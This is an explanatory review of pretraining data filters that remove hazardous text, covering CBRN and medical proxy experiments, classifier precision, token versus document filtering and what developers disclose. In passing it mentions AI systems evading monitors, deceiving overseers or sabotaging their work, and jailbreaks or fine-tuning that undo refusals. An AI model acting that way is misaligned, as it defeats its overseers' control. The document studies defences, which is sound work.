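# Pretraining data filters for hazards beyond weapons knowledge: scope, selectivity and scaling

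## What a pretraining filter does and how it is judged

A pretraining filter removes or masks selected text before or while a developer trains a language model from scratch, so that the model never learns what the text teaches. The best-known filters target knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the procedure is not specific to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of a model's training text. It also describes plans for detection tailored to individual harms. Anyone who wants to extend the method needs to know which hazards filtering can reduce, how much wanted ability the model loses as a result, and whether the effect changes predictably as models grow.

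### From corpus to model

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn input text into predictions. To set them, a developer collects a pretraining corpus, a body of text drawn largely from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the corpus the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have got a higher one. The training loss measures how poor the predictions still are. For a text of N tokens it is

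L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

with the sum running over all N positions. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Low loss on medical articles usually goes with knowing some medicine, because what comes next in such an article is often a matter of medical fact.

Pretraining is the expensive part of training a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to turn the raw model into a chat assistant. It costs far less, both for the developer and for anyone else who obtains the weights.

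### Why remove text beforehand

A developer can also deal with a dangerous subject after pretraining. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, while unlearning changes the model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Both cost less than retraining, so the case for filtering depends on their weaknesses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that refusal training leaves the ability in the model, and that a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or a little fine-tuning can bring it out. They argue that brief fine-tuning also defeats current unlearning methods. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, add that unlearning can damage other abilities. *Safety Pretraining* starts from the same premise, but its method also rewrites unsafe web text into safer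 narratives.

Filtering also has drawbacks. A developer has to choose the filter before pretraining, the most expensive step, and correcting a bad choice may mean more pretraining. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users can restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, whereas a company that controls access to its model can apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before it serves the result. A filter also has no effect on text a user pastes into the prompt. Filtering is therefore usually one safeguard among several. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups it with unlearning as a way of limiting what a model can do, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists it alongside post-training, monitoring, access control and testing before release.

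Developers have to rely more on filtering when a model's weights are open. A company that keeps the weights closed runs the model on its own servers, where it can screen requests and answers and cut off abusive users. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model and fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) designed the filters in *Deep Ignorance* mainly for open models, though they think closed ones could benefit too, since screening sometimes fails.

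### The steps of a filter

The developer first has to define the hazard, which may be the hardest step. Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same science serves medicine or defence as well as attack. Gene therapy uses viral vectors to carry genes into patients' cells, and network defenders need to know how attackers break in. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: green for general knowledge, such as what ransomware is; yellow for precursors, such as reverse engineering and expert-level virology; and red for the means of attack itself. They propose removing yellow knowledge to keep red out, while sparing as much green as possible. Any such line leaves some legitimate users with a less useful model. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one.

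The definition sets a forget domain, which is the subject or ability that the filter should keep out of the model, and a retain domain, which is everything the model should still learn. The most important part of the retain domain is the material closest to the forget domain, such as ordinary biology for a bioweapons filter or ordinary programming for a hacking filter.

The developer next needs examples labelled as hazardous or harmless, which experts or a stronger language model can supply. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a model write both kinds. The developer uses labelled examples to train a classifier, a smaller model that gives any piece of text a hazard score, say between 0 and 1. The classifier has to use little compute because it may have to process the whole corpus. Some pipelines reduce compute further by searching for listed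 keywords first and passing only the matches to the classifier. Keywords alone are crude because a word like "virus" appears in both medical and computer security texts.

The developer then scores the corpus and sets a threshold score above which the filter acts on text. A document filter removes the whole document, while a token filter masks or replaces only the hazardous tokens. Masking leaves those tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The model still processes them as context for later tokens and might learn something from them that way. Replacement prevents this by swapping the tokens for a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the text.

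Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original, and tests both. The two models should train on the same amount of text; otherwise the filtered model might do worse only because it had less training data. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool so that enough documents remained after filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data.

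### Precision, recall and the threshold

Suppose a classifier has scored a corpus of 1,000 documents, 40 of which are hazardous. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The numbers below are invented.

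| Threshold | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 24 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 156 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes 30 documents and misses 16 hazardous ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 12 of those 16 but also removes 18 more harmless documents. Lowering it to 0.2 catches only three more and removes another 132 harmless documents. Lowering a threshold never reduces recall, but with most classifiers each further gain in recall requires removing more harmless text than the one before.

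F1 is highest here at a threshold of 0.5, but that is not necessarily the right threshold. F1 weights precision and recall equally, while a developer who is worried enough about the hazard may accept very low precision for a little more recall. In most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 because it seemed the fairest way to compare filters. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

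Precision also depends on how common the hazard is. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the table catches 90% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless ones. Its precision is 0.97 on a test set that is half hazardous, but falls to about 0.03 on a corpus with one hazardous document in a thousand. A good F1 on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of what a filter will remove in practice. Low precision may still be acceptable, since the filter removes only 2.5% of the harmless text. But the losses tend to be concentrated in the subjects nearest the hazard, so they could include most of a corpus's virology.

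All these figures describe how well the classifier sorts text. They do not show what the trained model can do. A few missed documents might contain everything that matters, or the model might piece the same facts together from text that no reasonable classifier would flag. So the real test is the pair of trained models. For multiple-choice questions Chen and colleagues use a relative score,

(filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance).

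If the unfiltered model gets 45% of four-choice questions right and the filtered one 35%, the score is (35 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 0.5, meaning the filter removed half of the above-chance performance. A good filter brings this score well below 1 in the forget domain and leaves it near 1 in the retain domain. Selectivity is how much forget-domain ability a filter removes for a given loss of retain-domain ability. Comparing filters at a single threshold can mislead, because the stronger one may just have removed more text. It is better to train models at several thresholds and compare the whole trade-off.

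### Knowledge, skill and propensity

"Hazard" covers at least three things: knowledge, skill and propensity. Knowledge consists of facts, such as which pathogens a state once turned into weapons. Skill is the ability to do something, such as find a flaw in unfamiliar code. Propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as insulting or deceiving users. A model can have the facts without the skill to use them, and it can have both without any tendency to use them unless asked.

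Filters probably affect technical facts and skills differently. Precise technical facts tend to appear in a small part of the corpus, so a filter might catch nearly all of that text. The text that teaches a skill is more spread out. A model might learn to find flaws in code from millions of harmless programs, which would remain even if a filter removed every hacking tutorial. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem with their classifier, which finds text about a subject as a proxy for the text that makes a model good at it.

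It is also unclear whether filtering improves a model's propensities. Some researchers who filtered toxic text have suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is true of propensities, which require no precise knowledge, but not of scientific facts. This is a plausible way to reconcile the work on toxic text with the work on scientific knowledge. Some documents may affect both knowledge and propensities. A paper on how an AI system could evade its monitors, for example, might teach a model the method and give it some inclination to use it.

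### Proxy domains and question sets

Most experiments filter a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for the dangerous one. One reason is safety, since a public collection of weapons instructions for testing filters would itself be a hazard. Another is money. Small models do poorly on dangerous tasks with or without a filter, so measuring the filter's effect on those tasks requires larger models, which are expensive to train. Rathi and Radford could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as the forget domain (the knowledge to remove) and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Medicine is common on the web, and many exams test knowledge of it. But it is a far broader subject than, say, the enhancement of pathogens, so a filter that works on medicine may not work on a narrow hazard that shares most of its vocabulary with legitimate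 research.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests knowledge closer to hazardous knowledge itself. Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. They come from the yellow level, so they test precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning needed to use that knowledge to make a weapon.

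Multiple-choice questions can sometimes be answered correctly without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, where chance is 25%. They therefore set aside the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second version of the test, which presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

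The usual test for the retain domain is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced to measure what models learn in pretraining. It covers 57 subjects, from the humanities to the hard sciences, and its test set has about 14,000 four-choice questions, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025). The overall average can hide the damage that matters most, because a filter could ruin a model's knowledge of biology while barely changing the average. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects outside biology, and Chen and colleagues single out chemistry and biology.

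Small models often score near chance on such exams even without a filter, so researchers use loss instead, which can show differences long before a model can pass a test. Loss also allows comparisons across model sizes through the compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same forget-domain loss. It is not obvious in advance whether the slowdown should rise or fall with model size. A larger model could recover more of the retain domain from the remaining text, which would make aggressive filters more practical. It could also learn more from the few hazardous documents the filter misses, a possibility that Rathi and Radford raise for models much larger than those they trained.

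## Document filters built to remove weapons knowledge

In August 2025 two groups published the experiments that most later work on filtering builds on. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, filtered hazardous biology out of openly available text and released the models they trained on the filtered text. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both groups used document filters, which Rathi and Radford treat as the baseline their token filter has to beat.

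### The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues searched their main corpus, an English-language web collection of 410 million documents called DCLM, for keywords before using a classifier. They built the keyword list from 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected as hazardous for the WMDP benchmark. They ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, on 15,231 of these papers to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. In a second pass, the model kept only the terms it classified as relevant to biological risk on their own. They then dropped any term with more than 60% of its occurrences in ordinary biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

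The list is broad: a random sample of its terms includes filoviruses, the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and Taq DNA polymerase, a routine laboratory enzyme. A document matches if it contains at least two terms. About 8.4% of the web documents, or some 35 million, matched. The rest passed after only a text search, which runs on ordinary processors.

Matching documents can then go to a classifier. The researchers built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might miss the same facts in a news story. So the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lecture transcripts and exams, and added about 60,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. The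 classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

They set that threshold at 0.0105, so a document is kept only if the classifier scores every chunk as almost certainly harmless. This removed about 5% of the text used in the last stage of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2% of that text and under 1% of the main corpus.

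Most of what the blocklist catches is probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues report a precision of 58% on scientific papers and their rewrites, and 44% when web documents are added to the test set, with recall at 98% both times. The blocklist had already flagged every web document in that test set, so adding the harmless ones was bound to lower precision. Llama's labels are more informative, marking about 8,500 of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents, or 11%, as hazardous. If those documents are typical, a filter that used only the blocklist would discard nearly eight harmless documents for each hazardous one. The 98% recall is also hard to generalize to the web, because the test set contained no hazardous web pages that the blocklist had missed.

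The whole pipeline, including the classifier's training data, used 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training one language model used 3.14 × 10²², so filtering added 0.83%. About half of the filtering compute went to generating synthetic documents. Running the classifier over the matched text used about 0.25% of the language model's training compute. The percentage added by filtering should shrink for larger models, since training compute grows with both model size and the amount of text, while filtering compute depends only on the amount of text.

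Testing whether a filter works costs much more, because each version needs its own pretraining run. A $476,000 compute contract covered the runs for *Deep Ignorance*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists expense, errors and slow feedback as the main difficulties of such experiments, which helps explain why there are so few.

### Training the filtered models

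Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web corpus. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a short final phase of pretraining on better text. Half of this text was web pages, and the other half was academic papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-following examples. The researchers included more science than usual for this phase so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on WMDP for a filter's effect to show.

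Their "strong filter" removes, in both stages, every document that matches the blocklist. Their "weak filter" does the same in the main stage, but in the annealing stage it sends the matches to the classifier, which reduces removals there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The researchers replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had matched and the classifier had cleared. Ordinary web pages would also have kept the token count equal, but the model would then have seen less science, which alone might have lowered its biology scores.

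They also trained models with the other two combinations of blocklist and classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests and on MMLU. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

| Main stage | Annealing stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
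| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The filters' measured effect on biology knowledge depends on the test format. On the multiple-choice version, the model trained with the weak filter keeps half of the unfiltered model's above-chance performance. When the model has to score each answer without seeing the others, it keeps about 16% with the weak filter and none with the strong one. O'Brien and colleagues describe their best filters as bringing biology knowledge close to chance, but this is true only of the separately scored version.

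The multiple-choice scores probably overstate the filtered models' knowledge. Screening for guessable questions removed only the 405 that all three screening models answered correctly, so questions that only two of them could guess stayed in. The strongly filtered model still scored 49% on the removed questions, which shows how much a model trained on little of the relevant science can get right by guessing.

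The table gives little basis for ranking the four filters, because the two biology tests have only 868 and 1,076 questions, and sampling alone can move a score by about 1.5 percentage points. The gap between the unfiltered model and all four filtered models is much larger than that.

General ability held up well, given that the strong filter discarded more than 8% of the corpus. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. Small differences deserve little weight because, with one model per setting, there is no way to tell how much scores vary between training runs. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy rose from 47% to 54%. Removing virology is unlikely to have caused that. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than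 removing too much. The evidence supports this for broad exams, though researchers dispute how useful a filtered model would remain for biology.

A more serious reason for caution is that the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms and the classifier's examples include papers from which experts wrote the WMDP questions. The filter was therefore built from an unusually exact description of what the test would cover. A developer worried about another hazard may have no such collection and would have to guess what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to solve this problem and used the benchmark as their definition. Their corpus was also in English, whereas *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the many languages of internet text among the reasons filtering is difficult.

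### Filtering against the alternatives

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, a method that fine-tunes a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did slightly better on separately scored answers. Filtering takes more work and adds little protection against direct questions. Its main advantage is that it lasts longer. The filtered models kept scoring below the unfiltered one through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous papers, while circuit breaking soon failed. The filtered models could still use hazardous text supplied in the prompt.

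The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the hazardous papers in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one drastically altered and full of references to high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the annealing text. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. This is the most likely explanation, since false biology cannot teach true biology. If so, a filter that leaves a lot of related biology in the corpus may look weaker on such tests than it is.

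### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

O'Brien and colleagues settled on one pipeline early, while Chen and colleagues focused more on the classifier and compared several ways of building one.

Chen and colleagues trained their finetuned classifier, a language model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Their prompted classifier is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that needs no such training. They prompted it to flag whatever violates a "constitution", a written statement of which CBRN content is harmful, and tried two versions of the constitution.

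Holdout loss works more indirectly. The researchers specialise a copy of a model in harmful CBRN text, by fine-tuning it on such documents or by putting some in its prompt, and then compare its loss on a new document with that of an unspecialised model:

hazard score = loss of the ordinary model − loss of the specialised model.

If the specialised copy predicts the document much better, the document probably resembles the harmful ones. Like prompting, this method requires running a large model over every document.

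The other two methods use far less compute. FastText represents a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words, ignoring their wider order, and learns which of them indicate harm. It uses orders of magnitude less compute than even the small language model. Named-entity matching measures how densely a document mentions names from a list of dangerous items.

Chen and colleagues tested the classifiers on documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of the model without refusal training. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small finetuned model at 0.94. The researchers left the named-entity list out of this comparison because it covers only some of the harms.

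Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the finetuned model. They tried to improve this filter in two ways. Using the named-entity list to flag documents in parallel made no consistent difference, perhaps because the finetuned model was already catching most of those documents. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter ineffective, even though that classifier had performed best in the test on synthetic documents. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on CBRN questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

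Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that real web documents differ from synthetic ones, so a high score on synthetic documents may not carry over. The second is that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a finetuned model can learn it from labelled examples. Both are plausible, but the design of the test makes the first more plausible. The same model wrote the test documents and acted as the winning classifier. The task was also easy, because every document answered one of two kinds of exam question. Web pages vary far more, and a dangerous passage may take up two paragraphs of a long article on something else.

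The arrangement of the two steps also matters. If the classifier that uses more compute sees only what the lighter one has flagged, it can return documents to the corpus but cannot remove any that the lighter one missed, so its errors can only lower recall. This is worthwhile if it mostly restores harmless documents, but not if it clears hazardous text because the wording doesn't quite fit the constitution. The slight rise in CBRN performance may be noise, but performance did not fall, which suggests that too much of the hazardous text was returned to the corpus.

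### Working out the 33%

Chen and colleagues chose the finetuned classifier on its own and trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. They give the size of the models only as "medium". At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the unfiltered model was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed 33.7 − 30.8 = 2.9 of them:

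2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33.

This is the 33% reduction in the headline, which left two thirds of the measured ability in place. Accuracy itself fell by about 9% of its original value of 33.7%.

The reduction is from a small base, so the uncertainty matters. Chen and colleagues report each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points, which is still a clear effect. The source of the remaining 5.8 points is less clear. Some may be knowledge from documents that the filter missed, and some may be the kind of guesswork that O'Brien and colleagues found in the biology questions.

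The same formula allows a rough comparison with *Deep Ignorance*. Its strong filter lowered accuracy on the full set of biology questions, including those that reward guessing, from 52.8% to 39.9%, a loss of 46% of the above-chance score. This doesn't show that the filter is better, because the models differed, Chen and colleagues covered more subjects, and they used a high threshold, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much.

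Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless abilities at the chosen threshold, whether on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions, or in mathematics, prose and code. They measured prose and code by perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, and converted it to a score of 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity). A filtered model with 1% higher perplexity would score 0.99. The mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive.

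The two experiments are good evidence that a document filter can weaken a model's factual knowledge of a well-defined subject without much visible damage elsewhere. The evidence that a filter can remove such knowledge completely is weaker and comes mainly from the separately scored biology test. Neither experiment tested a skill such as hacking. Chen and colleagues propose extending the method to misaligned behaviour by removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its overseers or sabotage their work, but they did not try it.

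### What developers say they filter

Companies had started filtering for CBRN before either experiment appeared. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, describes removing harmful text from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The company reused filters from GPT-4o, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also mentioned filtering harmful content. None of the companies had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers told Fortune that companies keep pretraining secret because of competition and copyright risks. Chen and colleagues' post, published a few days later, is a partial exception, though it describes an experiment and not the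 training of a released model.

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already described data filtering as a common mitigation but considered its effectiveness a question for further research.

The 2026 disclosures mention more kinds of content but give hardly more detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a data pipeline that filters the training text, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, adds that OpenAI filters for "quality and safety", excludes some websites known for piracy, and takes measures against content that is illegal under EU law. OpenAI lists these measures as keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

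CBRN does not appear in that summary. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped filtering for it, because the EU form has a heading for illegal content but none for dangerous knowledge, and much of the science behind a weapon is legal to publish. A biosecurity filter could also easily fall under "safety".

OpenAI may also be changing its pretraining data to influence how its models tend to behave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes some of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to "the composition of our pre-training data". That could mean filtering out accounts of bad behaviour, but it could also mean adding examples of good behaviour or changing the proportions of ordinary text, neither of which is filtering.

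Anthropic's wording is just as general. The June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* mentions several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication (removing repeated text) and classification. Both a CBRN filter and a quality filter that only removes spam would fit that description.

Developers do filter for hazards beyond CBRN, but the ones they name are mostly types of content: personal information, illegal material and, for the Beam model, sexual content. These descriptions don't make clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic also removes text that teaches hacking. GovAI's August 2026 report covers cyberattacks as well as CBRN and includes filtering among its safeguards, but that does not show that any developer filters for cyber skills.

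For cybersecurity, both companies depend on other safeguards. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI filtered hacking text, the filter did not prevent the model from gaining this skill. OpenAI says its safeguards for this risk include monitoring the model's activity and restricting access to its weights.

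Anthropic released its June model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend critical software. The two have the same weights, so a pretraining filter cannot explain the difference between them. Filtering out the cyber skills would have removed them from the defenders' model too, unless Anthropic had pretrained a second model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a similar division.

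## Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter makes one decision about a whole page, so if only one paragraph is hazardous, it must either remove the harmless paragraphs too or leave the hazardous one in the corpus. A token filter can remove just that paragraph, or a few words of it. Rathi and Radford tested this in January 2026 and found that a token filter can weaken a model's medical knowledge as much as a document filter does, while doing less damage to its knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject they wanted to preserve.

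Earlier work gave some reason to expect that short passages matter. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was trained on English text but learned basic French, apparently from occasional French phrases quoted in English documents. Later work estimated how much each piece of training text affects a model's output and found large differences between tokens in the same document.

### The medical experiment

The forget domain is medicine, meaning clinically useful knowledge. It includes symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, medical devices, human physiology and disease, virology, and immunology. It leaves out public health, psychology, pregnancy, health policy, and non-medical genetics. Rathi and Radford based this definition mostly on the topics of the medical exams they planned to use as tests.

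The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. When trained on ordinary FineWeb, even the largest unfiltered models did so poorly on medical questions that filtering could hardly have lowered their scores. The models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and each trained on the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute, usually estimated at about 20 tokens per weight.

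For the smaller models, the researchers compared loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology articles from bioRxiv, and articles on other subjects from arXiv and PhilPapers. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to remove medical documents from the non-medical sets and non-medical documents from the medical set. They then dropped individual tokens that did not belong, such as non-medical words in a medical article.

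### Loss masking and removal

Rathi and Radford tried both masking and replacing the flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves these tokens out of the loss:

L = −(1/M) Σ mᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, and M is the number of unflagged tokens. Removal, their name for replacement, uses the same loss but puts a placeholder where each flagged token stood.

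Suppose the classifier flags only "insulin" in the sentence "She takes insulin before every meal." With loss masking, the model isn't trained to produce "insulin" after "She takes". But the word stays in the input while the model learns to predict "before every meal", so the model can still learn that people take insulin with food. With removal, it learns only that people take something before meals.

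Models learn from masked tokens in this way. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used loss masking for that purpose. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 4 billion tokens that included toxic Reddit posts, and masked the loss on the toxic sentences. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. It did better than the same kind of classifier on a model that had never read the posts, and better than one on a model trained on them without masking. The masked model's output was also far less toxic than that of the model trained without masking. In another experiment, models learned facts about invented people and things from masked documents and could answer questions about them while avoiding their names.

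That result is useful to a developer who wants a model to recognise toxic text. It is a concern if the aim is to keep knowledge out, because a model that can't write a pathogen's name but has learned what follows from it still has part of that knowledge. Rathi and Radford expected this difference, and removal was the harder of the two to undo by fine-tuning.

The difference may matter less for private data, a very different kind of hazard. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that masks passwords, account numbers and similar secrets in training text. The filter uses a public language model instead of a classifier trained on examples of secrets. It masks any short run of tokens, usually four, whose surprise (the model's average loss over the run) is high enough. A random password is improbable to any model that has not seen it before.

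To test the filter, Tyagi and colleagues planted 100 invented secrets in coding conversations and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on them. They then gave the model roughly the first three quarters of each secret and 128 attempts to complete it. The model's completions approximately matched 66% of the secrets after ordinary training and 2% after training with loss masking. Also hiding the masked tokens from the model gave 4% in a single run, which shows no benefit over loss masking alone. This is probably because the text after a random password contains no information about it, unlike the text after a disease name, which often describes the disease.

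They also pretrained GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million weights, from scratch on text with the same secrets. Recovery fell from 97% to 2% at the strongest setting, while masking the same number of tokens at random left it above 90%. So token masking can reduce at least one hazard besides dangerous knowledge. But surprise is a useful signal only where the unwanted text is also unusual. It separated planted secrets from ordinary code well, but did much worse on a broad collection of personal information, where a specialised detector did better. It would probably be a poor guide to dangerous biology, since a public model can predict much of that science quite well.

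### Why token filters lose less biology

The main comparison used models with 521 million weights. Rathi and Radford varied each classifier's threshold so that the filters removed 3% to 50% of the training tokens, and trained a new model at each setting. For any given rise in medical loss, the token-filtered models had lower loss on biology than the document-filtered models. Because the test covers a range of thresholds, the advantage can't come from one lucky setting.

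The explanation is that many documents contain a small amount of medical text. According to the token classifier, only 23% of FineWeb-Edu documents contain no medical tokens, and 37% are more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40% contain some medical text, but no more than a tenth. A document filter can remove the medical text in this last group only by discarding at least nine harmless tokens for each medical one. If it keeps these documents, the model trains on all the medical text in them.

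At its normal threshold, the document classifier flags 18% of documents, but the labelling method counts only half of the tokens in them as medical. The other half may well include the biology that a developer wants to keep, since articles on a disease often explain the affected cell or organ first.

The comparison of medical loss favours the token filter because the researchers used the same labelling method to train the token classifier and to pick out the medical tokens on which they measured loss. The document classifier learned from labels that Claude Sonnet 4 assigned to whole documents, so the test text matches its training labels less closely. Measuring loss also favours masking in particular, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, because masking acts directly on the loss of medical tokens. The exam results for the largest models are therefore an important check on the loss results.

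Glarou and Jaggi (2026), at EPFL, provide another check in *DETER*. They built their own versions of both filters as baselines for a different method, with medicine again as the forget domain and FineWeb-Edu as the corpus. Their document filter removes 20% of the tokens. Their token filter replaces 15% of them with placeholders, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data.

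| Weights | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

The token filter did about twice as much damage to both medicine and biology as the document filter, while filtering no more text. The ratio of damage in medicine to damage in biology was therefore almost the same for both filters at every size, between about 3 and 4. These figures alone show that token filtering is stronger, but not whether it is more selective.

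Token filtering is probably more selective than document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter already removes 99% of medical documents, and 55% of the documents it removes are harmless. Almost all the additional documents removed by a stronger filter would be harmless, so matching the token filter's effect on medicine would probably mean losing much more biology knowledge. Testing this directly would require document filters at several higher thresholds, which Glarou and Jaggi did not train.

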